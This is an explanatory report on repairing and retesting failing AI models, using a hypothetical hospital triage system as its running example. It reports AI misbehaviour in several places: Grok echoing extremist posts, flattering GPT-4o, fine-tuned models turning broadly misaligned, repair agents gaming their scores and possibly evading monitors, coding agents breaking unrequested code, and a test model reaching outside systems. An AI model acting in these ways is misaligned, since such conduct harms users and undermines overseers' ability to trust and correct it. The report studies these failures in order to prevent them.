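| Removing learned knowledge | Days to weeks | A topic or a set of training records | Reload the old weights, if the operator may keep them | Whether the knowledge is gone, and whether nearby knowledge survives |
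| Retraining | Hours for a small model, months for a large one | Gaps and errors throughout the training data | Return to the old model | Everything, as for a new model |

A hospital that rents its model can make the first three repairs itself. It can fine-tune only if the supplier allows it, and it usually needs access to the weights for the last three.

### Restrictions, prompts and filters

Limiting a feature is the only repair that works when nobody knows the cause of the fault. If the triage network's model starts giving gravely ill patients level 5, the least urgent, the network can have nurses check every level-5 ranking while the model continues to handle the rest. If 1,000 patients a day get level 5, checking them takes about 83 hours of work a day, or about half the hours in the 20 triage shifts the network still has.

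A new system prompt takes effect with the next request, because the software sends the prompt with every input. For the same reason, a sentence that corrects one fault can alter the model's behaviour on every other task. Prompts also correct some faults poorly. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) tried to rid a small Qwen model of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the model still failed on 35% of test questions of an unfamiliar kind, compared with 5.3% after fine-tuning. Detailed instructions written by software worked better than the examples in this test but worse in some others.

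In July 2025, a change to its instructions led Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to post antisemitic replies and praise Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. According to xAI, a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours before they disabled the chatbot.

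They then tested different versions of the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines: one to speak bluntly and not fear giving offence, one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and one to reply like a human and keep things engaging. When a thread contained extremist posts, Grok echoed them. None of the lines contains any reference to extremism, so a reviewer could easily have read them as harmless style advice. A test on threads with hateful posts would have been more likely to expose the danger.

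xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. By 15 July it had changed the prompt of Grok 4 again, this time because the model was looking up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The explanation of the first fault comes from the company responsible for it. And since the faulty lines got into the prompt by accident, the episode is better evidence of how far a prompt change can reach than of how often deliberate repairs go wrong.

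In April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, InfoQ (2026) reports. Anthropic found that the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the instruction alone might have missed the problem. The company withdrew it after four days.

Engineers can add a fixed rule to a filter in minutes, but a filter that is itself a trained model needs new examples and more time. In either case the main model keeps its fault, and the filter stops only the cases it recognises. Suppose a filter that looks for signs of the new virus catches 80 of the network's 90 extra errors a day. If it also flags 2% of the 9,900 correct rankings, nurses must check about 278 cases a day, which takes 23 hours. Filters against deliberate misuse are less dependable, because people can still get round language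 models' safeguards despite improvements, as *When AI Fails, What Works?* notes (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026).

### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour makes similar answers more likely. Engineers often use a low-rank adapter, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, W, holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are each 16 numbers wide, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Engineers undo the repair by removing the addition.

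A3, an agent built by Zhang and colleagues, does most of this work from a single example of a failure. It guesses what kinds of question provoke the failure and generates 20 harmful questions of each kind, along with 20 harmless ones that resemble them. Without the harmless questions, a model trained to avoid sycophancy could learn never to admit a mistake. The agent then fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting the mixture of harmful, harmless and ordinary training examples after each attempt.

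The repair reduced the Qwen model's sycophancy from 68% to 42% on an independent benchmark and hardly changed its scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. On the agent's own questions, the failure rate was 5.3%. The benchmark and the agent's questions measure sycophancy differently, but a team that checked only its own questions would have thought the fault was almost gone.

The same method worked much less well on a Llama model of similar size. With the settings Zhang and colleagues had chosen by hand for Qwen, Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, fell from 46% to 12%. The agent prevented this by using ordinary examples for 85% of the training, but then sycophancy fell by only a little over 2%. In another trial, fine-tuning Qwen on an existing set of examples meant to reduce sycophancy made the model more sycophantic.

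Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its answers to ordinary questions also began to include violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers did not intend, compared with none before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

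The broad change did not appear when the training examples included a user asking for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching, so the flawed code alone does not explain the result. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

A hospital's records might contain bad answers that nobody has noticed, and repairing a triage model with those records would train it on them. Other researchers have produced misalignment rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning models on harmful advice about medicine, finance and sport. A few bad records are unlikely to do this, though. In one follow-up experiment that Betley and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure, and a little further training on good examples reduced it. A smaller share of bad records could still teach the model wrong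 rankings.

Ordinary tests may miss such a change. The insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when a question's format resembled the training data, and some models misbehaved only when a particular word appeared. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on triage notes should therefore also ask it unrelated questions, some of them laid out like triage notes. Betley and colleagues used eight main questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They acknowledge that their tests may not predict harm in practice. They also found that stopping the training early was not a reliable remedy.

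Inspecting the training data offers only partial protection. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned a model on number sequences written by a misaligned one. The second model could become misaligned even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A team that uses a failing model to write its own repair data may therefore pass on faults that no one could find by reading the data.

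### Editing facts, removing knowledge and retraining

If a drug's recommended dose changes, engineers can try to alter that one fact in the model. A common method treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. Its weights W turn a list of numbers k, which represents the drug, into a list v, which represents what the model recalls about it. Engineers calculate a small change Δ so that

(W + Δ)k = v_new, while (W + Δ)k′ ≈ Wk′ for every other subject k′.

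After editing a model, researchers test whether it gives the new answer, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether unrelated facts have stayed the same. Edits meet this last condition only approximately, so each one may disturb other knowledge a little, and the disturbances can add up.

How many edits a model can take depends heavily on the editing method. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), methods that ignored earlier edits badly damaged language understanding within a few hundred edits. Methods that partly accounted for earlier edits lasted longer but could still deteriorate after thousands. A third group, designed to give the same result as making all the edits at once, preserved language understanding after 10,000. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that older methods declined sharply after 5,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while its own method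 performed well up to 20,000. In a 10,000-edit test in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), the established method AlphaEdit kept pace at first but then fell behind.

A likely cause is that repeated edits distort the directions in which a weight matrix amplifies its input most, and general abilities depend on these directions (*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, 2026). However, *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that early edits can help later ones succeed if the method rescales each edit using running statistics from the previous ones. Without this rescaling, performance collapsed immediately.

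A hospital that edits five facts a week makes 260 edits a year. At that rate, the weakest methods could damage its model in little more than a year, but reaching 5,000 edits would take 19 years. Most of these papers introduce their own editing method, so their favourable results need independent confirmation. When a dose changes, putting the new one in the prompt or in a document the model retrieves is usually safer than editing the model, because staff can read it there and remove it.

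Removing knowledge is harder than changing a fact because the same knowledge may affect many answers. One method trains the model to do worse on the unwanted material while still doing well on the rest, by minimising

loss on material to keep − λ × loss on material to remove

A larger λ removes more but is more likely to damage related knowledge. A model that no longer answers questions about a topic may still hold the knowledge in its weights, so testers have to probe for it in many ways. The removal can also be hard to undo. For example, if a patient has a legal right to have her records deleted, the hospital may not be allowed to keep the old weights for a rollback.

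Retraining can address more causes of failure than any other repair, including gaps in what the model has learned about the new virus, but somebody first has to collect and label the missing cases. A hospital may be able to retrain a small sepsis model in an afternoon. Large language models are far more expensive to train. Chen and Das cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 once, at 2020 prices. Existing prompts and thresholds may also no longer suit the retrained model, so for the operator, retraining is close to replacing the model.

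### Automated repair

AI agents can now search for repairs much faster than people can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the most direct evidence in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which they later retitled, more modestly, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's models.

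The agents tried to reduce ten failures in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards)
- obedience to instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing the task
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and saw the model's scores before trying again. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a full run cost less than $1,000, plus the cost of computing for training.

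Each test counted the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, which is zero if even one test shows no improvement. For all ten failures, the leading methods also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always to audits in which another AI model invented new situations to provoke the failure. But the faults did not disappear, and in two runs on sycophancy with the full set of tools, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

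For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the agents could learn from their results, while the researchers could not. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as a sign that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

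Monitors caught cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. In most of these, the agent submitted the same model again to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued a high score more aggressively might evade such checks. They also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

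Testing has sped up less than repair. The agents' methods had to pass a check on general ability, but a method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score could drop by 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, ten independent scores would all fall only about once in 1,000 times. The runs shared the same questions, so they were not fully independent, but a real loss is more likely than chance. Catching a drop of 2 points instead of 12 by the same rule would take about 7,200 questions instead of 200.

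Computers can run more benchmark questions quickly, but they can't shorten the week it takes doctors to learn whether a triage decision was right. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent intends any harm. Developers would then be confident in a model that was still unsafe. This danger is greatest when the work is hard to judge, whereas Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that already had tests. A new failure in the triage network would probably have no test, so staff would have to build one before agents could search for a repair.

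### How organisations say they respond

Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 news articles from three incident databases to study how organisations respond to AI failures. They used a language model to find responses in 6,893 of the articles and sort them under headings such as testing, monitoring and model security. They started from a list compiled at MIT but had to add four broad categories: restrictions on a system or its use, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. The new headings, which also include investigations and staff training, account for about 40% of the 23,994 labels.

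Restrictions include withdrawing a service, removing a feature and pausing a launch in one country. Air Canada, for example, suspended its chatbot after an incident that left the airline liable for a US$482 refund. Organisations in the denial category reject responsibility or dispute the harm, and may leave the system unchanged.

News reports are a biased sample of these responses. Journalists tend to hear about public failures, and they can easily report an apology, a lawsuit or a withdrawn product. A company that quietly restores last week's prompt may get no coverage. The articles therefore probably understate the use of prompt changes, filters and fine-tuning. Several articles can describe the same incident, and one written the next day cannot include a repair made a month later. Someone may still have acted in the incidents behind the 2,812 articles with no recorded response. Popchanovska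 and colleagues checked 300 of the classified texts by hand, but the labels record only what was in the articles, so they can't show which repairs worked.

### Choosing between repair and replacement

The choice between repairing and replacing a model depends on whether a sound fallback exists, whether people know the cause of the failure, and whether the fault is local, meaning it affects only an identifiable part of the system or type of case.

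An operator with a sound fallback should usually switch to it while engineers look for the cause. If they find the cause and the fault is local, they can make the narrowest repair that fixes it, test the repaired model and put it back into service. If they can't find the cause, or the fault affects many kinds of task, replacement is better, because they couldn't tell whether a repair had removed the fault or only its symptoms.

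If the operator has no sound fallback, it should restrict the affected tasks, provided staff can identify those cases and take them over. If they can't, the best remaining option is a repair that is quick to undo, such as a prompt change, while engineers prepare a more thorough one. When the records link delivers temperatures in the wrong unit, the network should repair the link and keep the model, because the cause is known and lies outside the model.

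Choosing between repair and replacement is harder in the case of the virus, because the cause is known and the fault is local, but the model lacks the relevant training data. Suppose a new line in the prompt removes 80% of the 90 extra errors a day. The remaining 18 would be slightly fewer than the 20 added by switching to the network's simpler fallback, if the virus did not affect the fallback. If the new line also caused three errors a day among other patients, the total would rise to 21 and the fallback would be better, but finding three new errors in 10,000 decisions would take a great deal of testing.

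## How much testing a changed system needs

The fourth premise of the case for agility is that a change does less harm than it prevents. The hospital network can't judge this without testing the changed system, and its tests of the old triage model are only a partial substitute.

### Why old results do not carry over

A test result applies to one model, in one harness, on cases like those in the test. Training adjusts a network's weights together, so a new version can behave differently on any input, even one unrelated to the reason for the update. An engineer who replaces one bolt in a bridge can reuse most of the old calculations because she knows which loads pass through that bolt, but nobody has such calculations for a language model.

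Test evidence can also become outdated when the model hasn't changed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a drone controller, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the racetrack, human champions easily outflew it.

### Negative flips

A new model with a better average score can still fail on cases that the old one got right, which are called negative flips. A positive flip is a case that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right.

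Suppose the network tests two triage models on the same 1,000 patients. The old model ranks 900 correctly and the new one 920, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The full results are:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 |

The new model corrects 70 of the old model's errors but gets 50 cases wrong that the old model got right. Its negative flip rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Some researchers divide instead by the 900 cases the old model got right, which gives 5.6%.

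The 880 patients whom both models got right or both got wrong tell the network nothing about which model is more accurate. The McNemar test therefore uses only the 120 flips. If the models were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to be positive as negative, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

χ² = (70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 3.33

If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). The network therefore can't be confident that the new model is better even on average, although it has seen 50 patients whom the new model misranked and the old one didn't. Each flip also counts equally, however serious the patient's condition. If the 50 include several heart attacks and the 70 are mostly sprains, the new model could be more dangerous despite making fewer errors.

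Flips can occur even when a model's design stays the same. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), two image classifiers had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those were negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy. Replacing the early network AlexNet with a far more accurate one still caused new errors on 3%.

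### People who have learned the old model's faults

A negative flip does more damage when people have learned to trust the model on that kind of case. Lauren Kahn predicted this problem for staff who have just switched models, and *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) had already reported a test for it, using a game with paid online workers. The workers had to decide whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they had the computer work out the answer instead. To make money, they had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, some workers got an AI that was right 85% of the time. They did better than workers who kept the old AI if the new one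 made no new mistakes, but worse if it made new kinds of mistakes.

The payoffs show how this can happen. Before the update, a worker who knows the AI's faults accepts its advice on 80 of 100 objects and earns $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 of the new AI's mistakes fall among those 80. If the worker still accepts the advice on all 80, she earns $2.60 from the 65 correct answers and loses $2.40 on the 15 mistakes, which leaves 20 cents. The game was artificial, and workers' results settled again as they learned the new faults. But the workers were told after each object whether the advice had been right, whereas a triage nurse may never find out.

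Bansal and colleagues also measured "compatibility", the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the triage example it would be 850 out of 900, or 94%. When they retrained a simple predictor of hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, the new version was better at ranking patients by risk but kept only 40% of the old version's correct predictions.

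A supplier that tests a new model only for correct answers can also miss the loss of other qualities that users depend on. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from the models that users could choose in ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had fitted their work to GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmer manner. Within days OpenAI made it available again to paying subscribers. The protest doesn't show that GPT-5 was less accurate, and people who complain aren't a random sample of users. Users' attachment to a model also doesn't show that the model is sound. Earlier that year, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the update flattered people.

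### Flips between versions of language models

A new version of a language model can also get wrong what the old version got right, and how often this happens varies widely. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of six model lines grade search results from 0 to 3 for relevance. They kept the prompts fixed and compared each grade with a human one. Replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 produced negative flips on 2.3% of the results, while replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini produced them on 28.0%.

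Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct grades, but their other figures are consistent only with a share of all results. Accuracy started below 61% and fell by 20 points on one dataset and 22 on the other, whereas losing 28% of the correct grades would lower it by about 17 points at most. If the 28.0% is a share of all results, the newer model misgraded nearly half of what its predecessor had graded correctly.

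Keeping the prompts fixed may explain part of the loss, since prompts often need rewriting for a new model. With a second prompt, which breaks the grading into questions, the same switch flipped only 11.5% of results. But in another update, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the second prompt raised the flip rate from 4.8% to 11.5%. An operator therefore can't predict the number of flips from the prompt or the new model's reputation.

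Rollbacks also cause flips. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of the grades from correct to wrong, while moving back did this to 21.8%, because the newer version had more correct grades.

Some apparent flips are noise. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question of a certain kind correctly, and a team runs it twice and compares the runs as though they came from different models, about 9% of the questions will look like negative flips. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) accounted for this noise by asking each version of a model the same 2,000 questions ten times. Llama's average score rose by 1.6 points between versions 3 and 3.1. Among the questions whose answers were neither always right nor always wrong, 34% became reliably easier for the model and 28% reliably harder. Testing each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the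 questions that hadn't changed.

Before attributing flips to a new model, the network can run the old model twice on the same cases and count the flips between runs. Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini tests three times and found that average accuracy barely changed, but different cases may have failed each time.

Adding to an agent's harness can have similar effects. *The Regression Tax* (2026) studied skills, which are written instructions that an agent can open when needed. Adding skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. Sometimes a skill's short description changed the agent's behaviour even though the agent never opened the skill.

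*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can also weaken a model's resistance to attack on particular inputs. The new model may handle an ordinary input correctly but fail on a manipulated version that the old model withstood. A team that compares the models only on ordinary inputs will miss this.

### Training a model to break less

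Developers can train a new model to stay correct where the old one was correct. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, with most weight on the images the old model had classified correctly. Negative flips, the images that the old model classified correctly and the new one did not, fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced flips further, to 1.70%, but the combined model had about 15 times as many parameters.

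*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Apple researchers, adapted the idea to language models. The method fine-tunes a small adapter for the new model on the task. Where the adapted model predicts the next word correctly, training keeps it close to the new model, and where it predicts wrongly, training pulls it towards the old one. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

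Both methods require access to the new model's weights, so a hospital that rents its model can't use them. They also assume that the old model's correct answers are still correct. If doctors have redefined a disease since the training data was labelled, the penalty preserves the answers that the update should change.

A cheaper idea is to keep both models and send the riskiest cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that a case will flip, such as low confidence in the new model or a large difference between the two models' probabilities. No sign worked best for every task and update. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when the researchers knew which questions the old model had got right, the new model's confidence ranked a flip as riskier than a success 82–85% of the time, where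 guessing would give 50%. Without that knowledge, which an operator lacks for live cases, the figure dropped to 59–63%.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Of the three trials they discuss, only one clearly raised accuracy, by 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. In the other two, using the old model lost roughly as many correct answers as it gained. Sheng and Lu chose the signs they used to judge risk after seeing the results, so an operator should expect worse results.

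### How much evidence rare failures demand

The 1,000 patients in the triage example are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. Suppose the network wants to show that a replacement gives a dying patient the lowest urgency in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the network needs enough cases that a model with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

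(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure appears, the network needs about 47,000 cases in all to support the same claim, and if two appear, about 63,000.

The software handles 30,000 patients in three days, but doctors who label 200 cases a day would take 150 days. Keeping the failing model in use during that time would cause 13,500 extra errors. To support the more modest claim that the replacement's overall error rate is below the failing model's 1%, the network needs only about 300 cases without an error.

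A strict test also rejects many good models. A model that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the rate the requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would have to fail no more than about once in 585,000 cases.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future cases. Ten notes about the same patient aren't ten independent cases, and 30,000 correct rankings from last summer don't show how well the system will handle a virus that arrived in the autumn.

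In 1993 Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to software that controls aircraft, which may be required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers running at once. They concluded that testing alone cannot establish failure rates this low. They also showed that extrapolating from how quickly engineers find and fix bugs would still take far too much testing.

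Their conclusion is an even bigger problem for systems that change often, because a new version starts with no record of its own. But a proof about a part outside the model can remain valid when the model changes. The network's rule that sends every patient with low blood oxygen to a doctor works the same way whichever model the network installs, as long as the rule still receives the right measurements.

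### Paired tests

Operators can legitimately test less if they know what each shortcut assumes. The simplest shortcut is to run both models on the same cases, as in the McNemar example, instead of testing each on its own sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90% to 92%, the network would need about 3,200 separate cases for each model. With paired cases and the flip rates in the example, it would need about 2,350 in total. If the models were more alike, with 3% positive flips and 1% negative flips, it would need fewer than 800.

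Pairing also saves doctors' time. If both models give a patient the same urgency level, that patient can't affect the difference in accuracy, so doctors need to label only the cases on which the models disagree. In the example, those are the 120 flips plus any patients to whom the models gave different wrong levels.

The shortcut is enough only if the network just wants to know which model is better. If both models misrank the patients with the new virus, the comparison will show no difference, so doctors still need to label a small random sample of the cases where the models agree.

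The comparison also has to be fair to both models. In a shadow test, the new model ranks live patients without affecting their care, which still follows the old model's ranking. If that ranking brought a patient to a doctor in time, she may recover so well that a higher ranking looks unnecessary in hindsight. Doctors should label the cases without knowing which model gave which ranking, and base the label on the patient's condition at arrival as well as the outcome.

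### Non-inferiority margins

A team may only need to show that a replacement isn't much worse than the old model. In a non-inferiority test, the team decides beforehand on the largest loss of accuracy it will accept, called the margin. The replacement passes if the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy excludes losses that large or larger.

In the example, accuracy rose by 2 points, with an interval from about −0.1 to +4.1. This doesn't show that the new model is better, but the model would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point, because the whole interval is above −1. The test requires evidence that the replacement is good enough. With too few cases, the interval is wide and even a good model will probably fail. By contrast, the check on general ability in Chen and colleagues' automated repairs passed any model that hadn't clearly become worse, so a small test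 made it easier for a bad model to pass.

For the network's live traffic, a margin of 1 point would allow 100 extra errors a day in a system that normally makes 10. Suppose the network instead chooses 0.05 points, or 5 extra errors a day, and the two models each get 0.1% of cases wrong but on different patients. It then needs about 63,000 cases, more than six days of traffic, for an 80% chance of passing the replacement. Doctors have to label only the cases where the models disagree.

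The method also assumes that the old model is a good standard. A replacement that is no worse than a failed model may be just as unacceptable, so the network should compare it with the old model's performance when that model was working well. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI systems are judged against people or older software that nobody formally certified, so "no worse than before" can mean very little. Small losses can also add up. If five successive updates each lose slightly less than 1 point, each can pass a test with a 1-point margin, but the system ends up almost 5 points worse. Comparing every version with one fixed reference prevents this.

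### Reusing evidence and choosing tests

Software engineers often retest only the part they changed and whatever depends on it. The triage network can likewise reuse some evidence. If it has tested the code that pages a doctor when the model returns a 1, that code will do the same with a new model. But if the new model returns a 1 twice as often, doctors will get twice as many pages and may respond more slowly, even though the paging code hasn't changed.

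Reuse fails when one part has come to depend on another without anyone noticing. *Experience Rot* (2026) gives an example with agents that remember how they used a tool. An agent schedules a meeting, listing the participants in a field called "attendees", and the service later renames the field "guests". The agent receives the new definition but copies its earlier request and fails, while an agent without the memory reads the definition and succeeds. With outdated experience, the success rate dropped to 23%, far below that of agents with no experience. Testing the memory or the tool alone would have found nothing wrong, because the memory was correct when the agent wrote it.

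Coding agents also change things that nobody asked them to change. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models worked through long series of requests to modify software. The most common cause of a model's first failure, at 44%, was that it carried out the request but broke something that already worked. Other language models assigned these causes, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, a team that lets an agent edit its harness shouldn't assume that the agent changed only what the request mentioned.

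For agents, reuse can mean replaying a recorded session. Suppose an agent wrongly issued a refund last week. Running the whole task again may not reproduce the mistake, because the model's answers vary and the customer's account has changed. *Chronicle* (2026) presents software that reruns only the steps a developer selects and uses recorded results for the rest. It also checks how many times each replayed step occurs. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, its tests caught every faulty version and accepted the repaired ones. The benchmark is small, and the method assumes that the changed agent will mostly follow the recorded path. If a new model looks up information that the old one never requested, the recording won't contain the result.

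The kind of change can also guide which tests to choose. If engineers correct the unit of a temperature, they should first test the system on patients with high and low temperatures. If they change suppliers, they need to test everything. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a small, fixed set of valuable cases, including past failures, and running it automatically after any change to the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or a large part of the documents. The test checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of private information and greater bias, but allows the wording to change.

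A fixed test set relies on new faults resembling old ones, so it misses faults that its authors didn't think of. It also becomes less reliable as engineers reuse it to choose between versions. Suppose they try ten prompts on the same 1,000 cases and keep the best. If all ten have a true accuracy of 90% and their errors are independent, the winner will look about 1.5 points better than it is, just by luck. To measure the winner's accuracy, the team needs a second set that it hasn't used to choose the prompt.

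*Recursive Governance* (2026) goes to the other extreme. It requires an organisation to suspend an affected agent as soon as the supplier releases a new model version, and to reinstate it only after a full new validation. It allows no exceptions for the two highest tiers of agents. This avoids guessing which evidence still holds, but it assumes that suspension does little harm. If testing took ten days and the triage network had no fallback, 100,000 patients would go unranked. If the network had pinned the old version and that version still ran, this would happen even though nothing in its own system had changed.

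### Safety cases that change with the system

These decisions about old evidence are easier if someone has recorded what the evidence was meant to show. A safety case does this by arguing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, breaking that main claim into smaller ones and linking each to evidence. The triage network might claim that its system ranks patients safely because the model rarely misranks them, the oxygen rule catches certain emergencies, and nurses can take over. When the network replaces the model, it has to reassess the first of these smaller claims and check the other two for hidden dependencies on the old model.

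Engineers in aviation and nuclear power traditionally wrote a safety case for a system that would stay the same for years. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed connecting a safety case's claims to live measurements, so that people can see when a claim has lost its support and revise it. Lee and colleagues build on this proposal with reusable patterns for systems that keep changing. They also point out that a supplier can update a model without notice, so that the owner's safety case no longer describes the system in use.

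*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends building the safety case from an analysis of how the system's parts control one another and what could go wrong. If each claim is linked to the hazard it addresses, engineers can tell which claims to revise after a change or an incident. This assumes the analysis was complete. If nobody recorded that the paging system relies on a certain number of level-1 patients, nothing in the safety case will show that this dependency needs checking.

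A living safety case also needs somebody to maintain it. Kapusta and colleagues require a plan for how an organisation will maintain confidence in a system throughout its life, and they make a declaration of assurance conditional on that work continuing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise argues that safety cases for frontier models should cover a system's whole life, since earlier work on alignment had concentrated on deployment. These papers mostly propose methods and offer little evidence that an up-to-date safety case catches more bad updates than a good set of tests, though such a case does help people see which tests are missing.

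### When developers repeat their own evaluations

Companies that develop frontier models have policies on when to test for severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes testing during training, before deployment and after deployment as typical.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires evaluations before the company deploys any covered model. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. This resembles a safety case with stated grounds for reopening it. OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because a better harness can improve the same model's performance.

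Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary source, gives the clearest account of when a changed model needs another review. According to the article, OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. For OpenAI's most capable models, EU rules also require the company to consider at least every six months whether the report needs updating.

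OpenAI's older policy sets requirements by level of capability. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that could open unprecedented new routes also needs them during development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that new data can reopen an earlier assessment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests, the company said it was rewriting these rules.

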